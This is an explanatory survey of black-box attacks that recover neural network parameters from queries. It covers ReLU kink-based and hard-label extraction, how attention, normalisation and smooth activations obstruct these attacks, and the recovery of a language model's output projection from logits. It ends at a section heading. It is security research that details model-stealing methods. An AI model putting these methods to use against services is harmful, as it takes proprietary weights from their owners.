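# Extracting transformer parameters through black-box queries: what attention, layer normalisation and smooth activations change

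## What it means to recover a transformer's weights from its answers

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into numbers. Its architecture fixes which operations it performs and in what order. Training sets its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers used inside those operations. Companies that sell access to a network usually keep the parameters secret and let customers send inputs and read outputs. Parameter extraction means trying to work out the parameters from those inputs and outputs alone. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are a recent target. Most of what researchers know about extraction comes from ReLU networks, which alternate linear maps with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

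*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives the usual definition. The attacker knows the architecture, queries the target on inputs of their choosing, and must return parameters that make a copy as similar to the target as possible. The target is an oracle, meaning that the attacker sees only its output for each input, so timing its replies or measuring its power draw counts as a different kind of attack. For convolutional image networks, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture, but the results on attention still rely on it.

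### Three aims

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several things that making a copy "as similar as possible" to the target can mean. The easiest goal is to copy behaviour. The attacker collects the target's outputs on many ordinary inputs and trains a new network on them. The attacker can then score the copy by how often it picks the right class (task accuracy), or by how often it picks the same class as the target, mistakes included (fidelity). The copy's weights need not resemble the target's, and the two may disagree on unusual inputs.

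Functionally equivalent extraction requires the same output on every input, but in practice researchers measure something weaker. In the 2020 definition, f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the set. The error bound therefore has to be considered together with the fraction of inputs it covers. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), which uses relative error instead, reports an ε of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for eight-layer ReLU networks, but only on 73% of the input space.

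The most ambitious aim is to recover the weights themselves. An attacker can't determine them exactly, because many parameter settings compute the same function, but can at best recover them up to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that alter no output. Parameters are identifiable if the input-output function determines them up to a stated list of symmetries. When that list is complete, any functionally equivalent copy has the right weights in this sense. Otherwise, a copy can compute the same function with weights that the listed symmetries don't account for. For example, a ReLU neuron that never switches on can have many different weights without affecting the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, recover the weights of a model's attention part up to symmetries, but build only a functionally equivalent replacement for the ReLU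 network that follows it.

Identifiability also doesn't provide a method for recovering the parameters. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network with q parameters is analytic (smooth in a strong sense, as with the activation SiLU), its outputs at 2q + 1 generic inputs determine the whole function. The theorem gives no efficient way to compute the parameters from those outputs. The paper also proves that no fixed finite set of inputs is enough for ReLU networks. For any such set, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden neurons each that agree on every input in it, because a ReLU network can contain a bump narrow enough to fit between the test points. In this respect smooth networks are easier to identify than ReLU networks, although ReLU networks are the ones attackers know how to extract.

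Bumps of this kind also make extraction infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input coordinate can have. With 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is about 2⁸⁰ queries. Every efficient attack therefore depends on the assumption that its target is not built like this, which seems fair for networks trained in the ordinary way.

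### The unavoidable symmetries

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 5·ReLU(x + 1)

Swapping the two terms changes the list of parameters but not f. A layer of m neurons has m! such orderings, and they all give the same answer to every query.

ReLU adds a second freedom, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) equals 6·ReLU(x − 2), so halving the neuron's incoming weight and bias while doubling its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. A smooth activation such as GELU doesn't scale this way, so the second freedom disappears.

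Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can also compute the same function with different weights. It compares tokens through the product KᵀQ of a key matrix K and a query matrix Q. If both were single numbers, K = 2 and Q = 3 would give the same product as K = 1 and Q = 6. For matrices, replacing Q by GQ and K by (G⁻¹)ᵀK leaves KᵀQ unchanged for any invertible matrix G. The value and output matrices, which carry the content that attention moves, can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a theorem that, for generic weights, plain multi-head attention has no symmetries other than these changes of basis and reordering the heads.

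In a head of dimension 64, G has 4,096 free entries. Many current models, however, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's place in the text. This rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so G cancels only if it commutes with the rotation. By Tran and colleagues' description of the group of matrices that still cancel, 64 free numbers remain out of the 4,096. In principle, more of a rotary model's query and key weights can therefore be recovered.

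This matters to anyone who interprets the weights or their gradients, but not to someone who only wants to run the copy. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied queries by c and keys by 1/c in a text classifier, checked that every prediction stayed the same, and then pruned attention heads by gradient size in both the original and rescaled versions. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%.

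### What the attacker sees, and what the attacker may send

Classifiers and language models compute logits, one raw score for each class or possible next token, and then turn them into probabilities. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a common scale of five levels, S1 to S5, for how much of this output an attacker sees. Work on transformers needs another level, in which the attacker can query one layer on its own.

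| Access | What one query returns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label (S1) | The winning class; one bit if there are two classes | All scores |
| Top probabilities (S2, S3) | The best class, or the best k, with probabilities | The probabilities of all other classes |
| All probabilities (S4) | The full distribution | Any constant added to all logits alike |
| All logits (S5) | Every raw score | The values inside the network |
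| Raw output of one isolated layer | The numbers that layer computes, with nothing after it | The values inside that layer |

A value query asks an oracle for real numbers, so an attacker can estimate a slope by comparing the outputs at two nearby inputs. A hard label changes only where one class overtakes another, so it gives no slope elsewhere. Real services have tended to fall in the middle of the table. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no production model that returned complete logits, though several returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. The bottom row is a mathematical setting.

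The inputs an attacker can send are a separate question, and perhaps the more important one for transformers. The ReLU attacks feed in arbitrary real numbers and change them by tiny amounts. A language model accepts only tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, an open-weight model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the model replaces each with a fixed vector of at least 4,096 numbers. At each position, the attacker can therefore choose only among 32,000 points and cannot send anything between them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues list this first among five reasons why ReLU attacks do not extend to production language models. The other four are activations other than ReLU, components such as attention and normalisation, model size, and outputs of limited precision.

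Work on attention avoids the token problem by assuming that the attacker can submit vectors directly. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, let the attacker submit any sequence of real vectors to a single attention layer and read off one real number, and Kim and Kim do the same. Their counts of the queries needed to recover a head therefore assume inputs that a chatbot user could not type.

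### One transformer block, part by part

Let a text consist of N tokens t₁ to t_N, and let d be the width of the model. All vectors are columns. The model keeps one running vector x_i of length d for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. It starts from the embedding:

x_i = E[t_i] + p_i

E is a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, and p_i is a vector that encodes the position. RoPE models usually drop p_i and rotate queries and keys instead.

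In a pre-norm block, the common design today, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the two standard ways to rescale:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √v + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x[1]² + … + x[d]²) / d)

Here m is the mean of the d entries of x, v is their variance, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Implementations add a small constant ε under the root to avoid division by zero. Without ε, RMSNorm discards the length of its input. With γ = 1, for example, it maps (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13). Below, Norm stands for either operation.

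Write u_i = Norm(x_i) for what attention reads. Attention has H heads, each of dimension d_h, with key, query, value and output matrices K_h, Q_h, V_h and O_h. For head h and token i:

W_h = K_hᵀ Q_h / √d_h

a_h(j, i) = exp(u_jᵀ W_h u_i) / Σ_k exp(u_kᵀ W_h u_i)

attention_i = Σ_h O_h Σ_j a_h(j, i) V_h u_j

The sums over j and k run over tokens 1 to i, because each token in a language model can use only itself and earlier tokens. W_h is the score matrix, and u_jᵀ W_h u_i is token j's score when the head computes its output at token i. The second line is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. If two tokens have scores 0 and ln 3 and values 2 and 10, their weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the head returns 8. The score multiplies one input vector by another, which no layer of a plain ReLU network does.

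Extraction papers usually simplify the last line by observing only the final token and reading the head's output through a fixed vector o_h, which gives a single number. V_h and o_h then matter only through the value vector v_h = V_hᵀ o_h, and head h contributes Σ_j a_h(j, N) u_jᵀ v_h. The goal is to recover the pairs (W_h, v_h), because these scalar outputs don't determine K_h, Q_h, V_h and o_h separately. Even the pairs are not always identifiable. If v_h is zero, the head returns zero whatever W_h is, and if two heads share the same W_h, only the sum of their value vectors can be recovered.

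The block adds the attention output to the stream, and then does the same with a feed-forward network (FFN), which treats each token separately:

x_i ← x_i + attention_i

x_i ← x_i + FFN(Norm(x_i))

FFN(z) = W₂ σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

This is residual addition. The original transformer of 2017 instead normalised after each addition. W₁ typically widens the vector and W₂ returns it to length d. The activation σ may be ReLU, but many transformers use GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Llama-style models use a gated version called SwiGLU, W₂(SiLU(W_g z) ⊙ W_u z), which multiplies the outputs of two branches elementwise. The gate restores a scaling freedom because, as Kim notes, multiplying a row of W_u by c and dividing the matching column of W₂ by c leaves the output unchanged.

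After the last block comes a final normalisation and the output projection U, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry:

logits = U · Norm(x_N)

A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token.

The residual stream has a rotational symmetry that runs through the whole model. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that RMSNorm with a single scalar gain commutes with rotations, because a rotation does not change a vector's length. Rotating the entire stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it therefore leaves every logit unchanged. For a model of width 2,048, the rotation has about 2.1 million degrees of freedom. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues accordingly prove that exact recovery of U is impossible for a transformer with residual connections, even for an attacker who sees every logit.

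The ReLU attacks need a piecewise linear function, which is a linear map plus a constant within each region of its input space. They search for the kinks between regions, where a single neuron switches on or off and the slope jumps. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues listed six assumptions behind their attack and called only the ReLU activation fundamental. In the block above, the residual additions and the output projection are linear, but normalisation, softmax and GELU or SiLU are not piecewise linear. Which of these parts can an attacker recover through queries, and how does each affect the methods that work on ReLU networks?

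## How ReLU networks were extracted, 2020 to 2026

The methods that work on ReLU networks come from cryptography. A block cipher scrambles a message in rounds, each with a secret linear step and a public nonlinear step. A ReLU network has the same layout, with weights in place of the key. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues treated extracting those weights as a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages, looks at their encrypted versions and works out the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and nobody designs neural networks to resist them. ReLU networks are also exactly linear in the neighbourhood of almost every input, a weakness that no good cipher shares.

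Researchers could already extract networks with one hidden layer, but not very precisely. Parallel work in 2020 extracted two layers, using tens to hundreds of millions of queries.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

Call the neuron with input x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 A, and the neuron with input 3x₁ − x₂ B.

The attacker searches for kinks along a line, here x₂ = 0 with x₁ = t varying. Pairs of value queries give the slope at any t. The slope is 0 at t = −2 and −1 at t = 3, so some neuron must switch in between. At t = 0.5 the slope is −3, which differs from both ends, so each half contains a kink. If a half contains only one, f follows a straight line on either side of it and the two lines cross at the kink, so computing the crossing point is quicker than halving further. For the right half the lines are −3t and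 −t − 2, which meet at t = 1 with the value −3. One more query confirms that f(1, 0) = −3. If the interval contained several kinks, this check would almost always fail, and the attacker would go back to halving. The same calculation puts the other kink at t = 0.

The attacker then measures the slope in both coordinates on either side of each kink. At (1, 0) the slope changes from (−3, 1) on the left to (−1, 5) on the right, a jump of (2, 4). At (0, 0) it changes from (0, 0) to (−3, 1), a jump of (−3, 1). B is on at both sides of A's kink and adds the same slope to each, so subtracting cancels it and leaves A's incoming weights (1, 2) times its outgoing weight 2. A hundred other neurons would cancel in the same way, but only because the function is exactly linear on each side.

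These jumps show that A's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. A's input is zero at (1, 0), so its bias on that scale is −1. B's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1, and its bias is 0. Because f bends upwards at A's kink and downwards at B's, A's outgoing weight is positive and B's is negative.

The jumps don't determine the scale of each neuron, but this is harmless because rescaling is a symmetry of ReLU networks. They also don't determine which side of its kink each neuron is active on, and this does matter. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the term 2·ReLU(1 − x₁ − 2x₂) has its kink in the same place as A's term and makes the same jump of (2, 4). The two terms differ by 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which has no kinks, so measuring jumps cannot distinguish them.

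To find A's active side, the attacker looks for a step that changes A's input but not B's. Knowing the weights up to scale is enough to compute one. The step (1/7, 3/7) raises x₁ + 2x₂ by 1 and doesn't change 3x₁ − x₂. From (1, 0), where f is −3, this step leads to a point where f is −1. The opposite step leads to a point where f is still −3, so A outputs zero on that side.

Such a step exists for every neuron only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. Carlini and colleagues concede that almost all interesting networks are wider than their input somewhere, and for those the attack has to guess the signs. The example has four combinations to try. The slope at (−2, 0) is (0, 0), whereas flipping A's sign would make it (−2, −4), flipping B's would make it (3, −1), and flipping both would make it (1, −5). A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations.

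### Several layers

Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the rest as a smaller network that takes this output as its input. Although every step is more complicated in deeper networks, they can remove one layer after another this way until only a linear map remains, which they can find by solving linear equations.

A search along a line now finds kinks from all layers at once. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface that spans the whole input space, so any two kinks on it give the same weight direction. The surface for a neuron in a later layer is flat only within a region and bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's surface, so two of its kinks, treated as first-layer kinks, will usually give different directions. The 2020 attack therefore collects well over N log N kinks for a network of N neurons, enough to find each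 neuron at least twice, and keeps the directions that recur.

From the second layer on, the attacker can't change one hidden value at a time, so they move the input in random directions, compute how each move changes the hidden values, and solve linear equations for the neuron's weights. About half of the neurons in the previous layer output zero at any given input, and the weights attached to those neurons can't be recovered from that input. One kink might give (3, −1, ?, 2) and another (6, ?, 4, 4). If the attacker doubles the first list, the two agree wherever both have an entry, so they very likely belong to one neuron with weights (6, −2, 4, 4) up to scale.

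To recover signs in wide layers, Carlini and colleagues use a neuron in the next layer. The attacker follows that neuron's kink surface as it bends and collects many points on it. All these points satisfy a single linear equation in the outputs of the layer under attack if the signs are guessed correctly, but almost certainly no such equation exists if they are not. The number of queries grows only linearly with the layer's width, but the number of possible guesses doubles with each neuron.

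Numerical errors also build up from layer to layer. Estimating slopes from nearby points leaves an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights, which grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer and can make the third unrecoverable. The attacker can reduce the error by using the unfinished copy to predict where a neuron's kinks should lie, finding the true kinks nearby, and then solving for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

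The results look like this. A network written 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Bound on output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
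| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The 2019 method of Jagielski and colleagues needed only 1.2 million queries on the 784-128-1 network, but the bound on its output error was 34. The newer attack's high precision depends on an oracle that computes and returns its output in 64-bit arithmetic. The well-known figure of 100,000 parameters is for a network with a single hidden layer. The deepest network in the table has three hidden layers and about a thousand weights.

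### Faster signs, and the trouble with depth

Guessing the signs was the bottleneck, and in 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a method that avoids it. Its running time is polynomial, so it grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each added neuron. The attacker starts at a kink of the target neuron and moves a little to either side. On the active side, the change in the neuron's value passes to later layers. On the other side, ReLU sets the value to zero, so the output tends to move less. Other neurons also respond to the movement and can make any single comparison unreliable, so the method takes a vote over many kinks.

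Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered the signs of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, about 1.2 million parameters, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. As Liu and colleagues point out, the experiment assumed that the attacker already had every weight up to sign. Nobody could recover all those weights in practice, so the experiment did not show that a deep network could be extracted. Foerster and colleagues combined weight recovery with sign recovery and could not recover weights beyond the third layer. They also found neurons for which the vote stayed close to a tie however many kinks they added, and for those they went back to guessing.

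Liu and colleagues trace the failure at depth to two causes. First, the linear equations for a neuron's weights may not determine them. Each ReLU layer sets some values to zero, so after several layers small changes to the input may reach only a few directions in the hidden space. The original attack does not detect this and returns a wrong answer. Second, kinks from deeper layers can happen to be consistent with one another and be mistaken for neurons of the layer under attack, which the 2020 paper had described as exceedingly unlikely. Liu and colleagues found ways to obtain enough independent equations and to filter out the false neurons. They also combined two of the polynomial-time methods for recovering signs, so the signs of neurons with a near-tied vote no longer have to be guessed.

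Liu and colleagues call the result the first end-to-end extraction in polynomial time. It covers eight hidden layers, while earlier attacks stopped at three. However, the networks in the complete demonstration have only eight neurons in each layer. The one for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 6,272 weights in the first layer, where extraction is easiest, and 456 in all the deeper layers combined.

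### Seeing only the label

All of this requires logits, because an attacker who sees only a hard label can cross a kink without detecting it. Baum posed the hard-label version of the problem in 1991. In 2024 Yi Chen and colleagues gave an attack that needs polynomially many queries but exponential time, and demonstrated it on networks with at most four neurons.

The attack that Carlini and colleagues published later in 2024 starts from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie. The logits are linear within any region where no neuron switches, so the boundary is flat there. It bends only where it crosses a kink. Suppose the example network answers "yes" when f(x) > 1 and "no" otherwise. The boundary is the line 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 3 where A is on and B is off, and −x₁ + 5x₂ = 3 where both are on. These lines meet at (3/14, 9/14), which lies on B's kink line 3x₁ = x₂.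 The attacker can find such a point from labels alone. They locate two nearby boundary points, each by repeatedly halving the distance between a "yes" input and a "no" input, then continue in a straight line through the two points until the boundary turns away.

With d inputs, the kink surface of a first-layer neuron has d − 1 dimensions, and the place where the boundary bends has d − 2. Determining the surface therefore takes at least two bends from the same neuron, and two are usually enough. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the neuron's weights up to scale. For later layers, the attacker first maps the bends through the layers already recovered. To find the neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend and checks on which side a neuron in a later layer switches sooner, which tends to be the active side.

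The attack cannot detect a neuron whose kink never meets the decision boundary. In the example, this happens to A, because f never exceeds 0 along A's kink line and the boundary is where f equals 1. Missing A does no harm here, because a copy that treats A as always on gives the same labels everywhere. Carlini and colleagues expected such neurons to be rare in normally trained networks.

Their main experiment attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers, three of 256 neurons and one of 64. The previous hard-label attack would have taken 2²⁵⁶ steps on it. The parameter count is by far the largest in the hard-label literature, but the experiment was a proof of concept that used information from inside the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the sign recovery used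 the true weights to compute the directions perpendicular to the boundary, and the network's internal state to detect when neurons switched. A later update of the attack adds a demonstration that uses only labels, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

The published running time also leaves out the work of sorting bends by neuron, which requires comparing up to a million of them in pairs. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the original comparison would take about 826,000 hours (94 years) for 100,000 bends in the first layer of the same CIFAR-10 network. Their method computes an approximate weight vector from each bend and checks whether two vectors are nearly parallel. It recovered the layer in 6.4 hours, although they too used the network's true gradients to find the bends. They used labels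 alone on a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and recovered the weights of two layers up to sign, together with 26 of the 64 neurons in the third.

### Neurons that hardly ever switch

A polynomial-time attack must find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this on 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, trained on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They fed in random Gaussian vectors and identified the neurons in each layer that were most rarely on or most rarely off. The probability that these neurons switched fell exponentially with depth.

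If a neuron is on with probability p, the attacker finds its bends at a rate roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that the neuron is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other. The attacker finds the bends of a neuron that is off for one input in a million about 250,000 times less often than those of a neuron that is on half the time.

An attacker can safely set the weights of a neuron that is almost always off to zero. But a neuron that is almost always on contributes to nearly every output, and an attacker who never sees it switch can't recover its weights. Ito and colleagues show that missing even one such neuron causes errors in the next layer's recovered weights, even with perfect arithmetic. Finding an input that switches the neuron can take exponentially many queries, and such an input may not exist.

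When a neuron's bend is hard to find, cross-layer extraction uses neurons in the next layer, whose bends are easier to find. A neuron that is always on acts as a linear map, so the attacker can recover its weights combined with those of the next layer. The copy behaves like the target as long as the hard-to-find neurons keep their state, so it can go wrong only on inputs that the attacker and other users are very unlikely to encounter.

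The evidence for exponential growth comes from experiments on two small image datasets, with one training recipe and one distribution of random inputs. These experiments show that ordinary training can break the assumption behind the polynomial-time claim, but not how often this happens in other networks. Liu and colleagues had already found neurons of this kind that were almost always on, in the setting with full logits, and saw no need to treat them separately.

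The hard-label attack's other weak point was recovering the neurons' signs. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the boundary walk on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. Individual votes on a neuron's sign were right only 52% to 57% of the time. In the seventh layer, the majority vote was wrong for 9 of the 64 neurons, one of them with fairly high confidence. An attacker correcting these errors by guessing would have had to try 2⁴⁵ combinations for that layer alone.

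Tang et al. and Ito et al. (2026) both replaced the walk with a comparison at the bend. In the example, the boundary is perpendicular to (2, 4) where B is off. Where B is on, it is perpendicular to (−1, 5), which is (2, 4) plus B's jump of (−3, 1). The perpendicular on the active side therefore includes the neuron's own weights, so it tends to align more closely with them, in either the same or the opposite direction. B's weight direction (3, −1) has a cosine of 0.14 with (2, 4) and −0.50 with (−1, 5), so the larger absolute value correctly identifies the active side. In deep layers the attacker must first correct for how earlier layers stretch the input space, and must still combine many bends. But the attacker already has all the data from recovering the weights, so the comparison usually needs no further queries.

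Ito and colleagues tested a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five using 50 bends per neuron, whereas the walk needs about a thousand bends per neuron beyond the first layer. Tang and colleagues combined their version with a system of linear equations and recovered all 512 signs of the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 469 when the walk was combined with the same equations. Like others before them, they assumed that the attacker already knows the earlier layers and the target layer's weights up to sign.

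The complete attack by Ito and colleagues is therefore the better guide to what an attacker can do with labels alone. Without access to the networks' internals, they extracted networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures. Ito and colleagues believe this is the first such extraction of trained deep networks, though these networks have far fewer parameters than the 935,370 in the earlier experiment.

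### Convolutional networks

Attacks in 2026 also reached convolutional networks, the classic design for images, which slide a small set of weights across the picture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) write each convolutional layer as a large matrix in which the same few weights recur, so kinks at different positions in the picture give information about the same unknown weights. Their hard-label attack covers networks that average neighbouring values between layers. Chen and colleagues attack networks that take the maximum instead. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries.

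Averages are linear and maxima are piecewise linear, so both extensions could keep the properties that the 2020 attack relies on, whereas an extension to transformers has to give them up.

### What the attack requires of its target

Replacing GELU with ReLU would bring the kinks back, but it would not make a transformer block piecewise linear. Consider a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b that reads its input x, of length d, through RMSNorm, with the gain γ equal to 1 and without the small constant ε. It switches where

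w·x = −b ‖x‖ / √d

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This is the set of all inputs at a fixed angle to w. With b = 0 it is a flat surface, but with any other bias for which the neuron can switch it is generally a cone, and two kinks on a cone no longer give the same direction.

Stripping off layers is also harder, because attention comes before the FFN in every block. The attacker has to recover attention before they can compute the first FFN's input, and attention has no kinks to search for. Residual addition alone doesn't make this harder, since an attacker who knows a layer exactly can also compute the sum.

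| What the attack uses | What it is for | What violates it in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Kinks | Each shows where one neuron's input is zero | GELU and SiLU, which bend gradually; the softmax in attention |
| Exact linearity between kinks | All other neurons drop out when the attacker subtracts slopes | Attention scores, which multiply inputs by each other; softmax; division by the input's size in LayerNorm and RMSNorm |
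| Kink surfaces that are flat within a region | The attacker can tell which kinks belong to the same neuron | LayerNorm and RMSNorm in front of the FFN; the attention layer before it |
| Free real-valued input of fixed length | The attacker can take tiny steps in any direction | The embedding table, which accepts only tokens from a vocabulary; attention, which takes texts of varying length |
| Layers that the attacker can strip in turn | Each recovered layer leaves a smaller network of the same kind | Attention in front of every FFN, together with the residual stream that carries earlier outputs past each layer |

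## How the last layer of language models was extracted, 2021 to 2024

The ReLU attacks work from the input towards the output. Attackers got further on language models by starting at the output, where a linear map turns the last hidden vector into logits. They first recovered this map for classifiers built on public models, and three years later for language models that OpenAI sold access to.

### A private classifier on a public encoder

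One way to build a text classifier without much training is to take a public language model, the encoder, and add one linear layer trained on private data. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked such classifiers. They call the setting grey-box because the attacker has the encoder's weights but not those of the added layer.

The encoder turns a text into a vector y of length n, and the private layer computes the logits Ay + b, where A has one row per class. The attacker can run the encoder, so they know y for every text they send. Each answer gives linear equations in the unknown entries of A and b, and n + 1 texts with sufficiently varied vectors are enough to solve for them. The attacker doesn't need to choose the vectors, so ordinary sentences work as queries, which also makes the attack hard to tell apart from normal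 use.

Most services return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this barely hinders the attacker. A log-probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every class, so subtracting the first class's value from the others removes that amount. The attacker then recovers A and b except for a shift common to all classes, which doesn't affect any probability.

The main test used BERT-base, a Google encoder whose vectors have 768 entries. When the owner had frozen the encoder and trained only the added layer, 1,536 queries (twice the vector length) gave a copy that agreed with the target on every test input. For a two-class task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, 769 queries were enough.

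The attack was perfect only against the frozen classifiers, which were not very accurate. They got 75% right on the sentiment task and 43% on a task with three classes, where guessing gets 33%. Fine-tuning the encoder together with the new layer raised these figures to 91% and 83%. But the public encoder's vectors then only approximated the target's, and the copy's agreement with the target fell to 83% and 44%.

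Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried to fix this by training a copy of the whole classifier on the target's answers, then solving the linear system with the copy's encoder in place of the public one. With thousands of queries, the combined method usually beat training alone, but by at most 3 percentage points in accuracy and 4 in agreement. With only one or two thousand, it more often did worse than training alone, probably because the trained encoder was still too different from the target's.

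### When everything below the last layer is unknown

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues attacked production models without needing to know the encoder. They treated everything below the output projection as an unknown function, so they didn't know any of the input vectors to the layer they wanted to recover.

The final normalisation outputs a vector g with d entries, and the output projection U maps it to the logits, Ug. U has far more rows than columns. In the smallest LLaMA model it is 32,000 by 4,096, so the 4,096 entries of g determine all 32,000 logits. However many prompts the attacker sends, the logit vectors stay within a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions.

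As an example, a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two might produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) for three prompts. Normalisation would restrict the length of g, but we ignore that here.

| Token | Row of U (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
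| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of logits, one per prompt. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the third, so the columns span two dimensions, and more prompts won't add a third dimension. The attacker concludes that the width is two.

The first two columns, placed side by side, also give the matrix U up to an invertible factor. They equal UG, where G has columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know G, but a copy can use UG in place of U and get the same logits by replacing g with G⁻¹g. For the third prompt, the copy would use (−1, 1) where the target uses (2, −1).

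Recovering the layer "up to symmetries" here means recovering it up to an unknown matrix G. In the smallest LLaMA, U has 131 million entries, about 2% of the model's parameters, and G has 16.8 million. The final normalisation puts the logits on an ellipsoid, which in principle narrows G down to a rotation, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this for large models.

Real models round their numbers, so one column is never exactly a combination of the others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of the whole table of logits. These measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Directions that come from the hidden vector have large singular values, while those that come only from rounding have tiny ones, so the width is the number of values before the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of sizeable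 singular values grew with the number of prompts but stopped at 2,048. The same computation, called a singular value decomposition, also gives an estimate of UG that uses all the prompts and is more precise than one based on d columns.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models with widths from 768 to 8,192. For five of them, the estimated width was off by at most one. The method estimated 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose specified width is 768. At the model's default precision, its final vectors occupy only 757 directions. The other 11 appear in 64-bit arithmetic, with much smaller singular values. The attack therefore measures the width that the model effectively uses, which can be less than the width in its specification.

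To check the recovered matrices, they found the G that gave the best match and measured the remaining error. It ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ per weight, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialised matrix. The error was small enough to show that the attack had found the right matrix, but much larger than the errors of the ReLU attacks.

### Rebuilding logits from restricted answers

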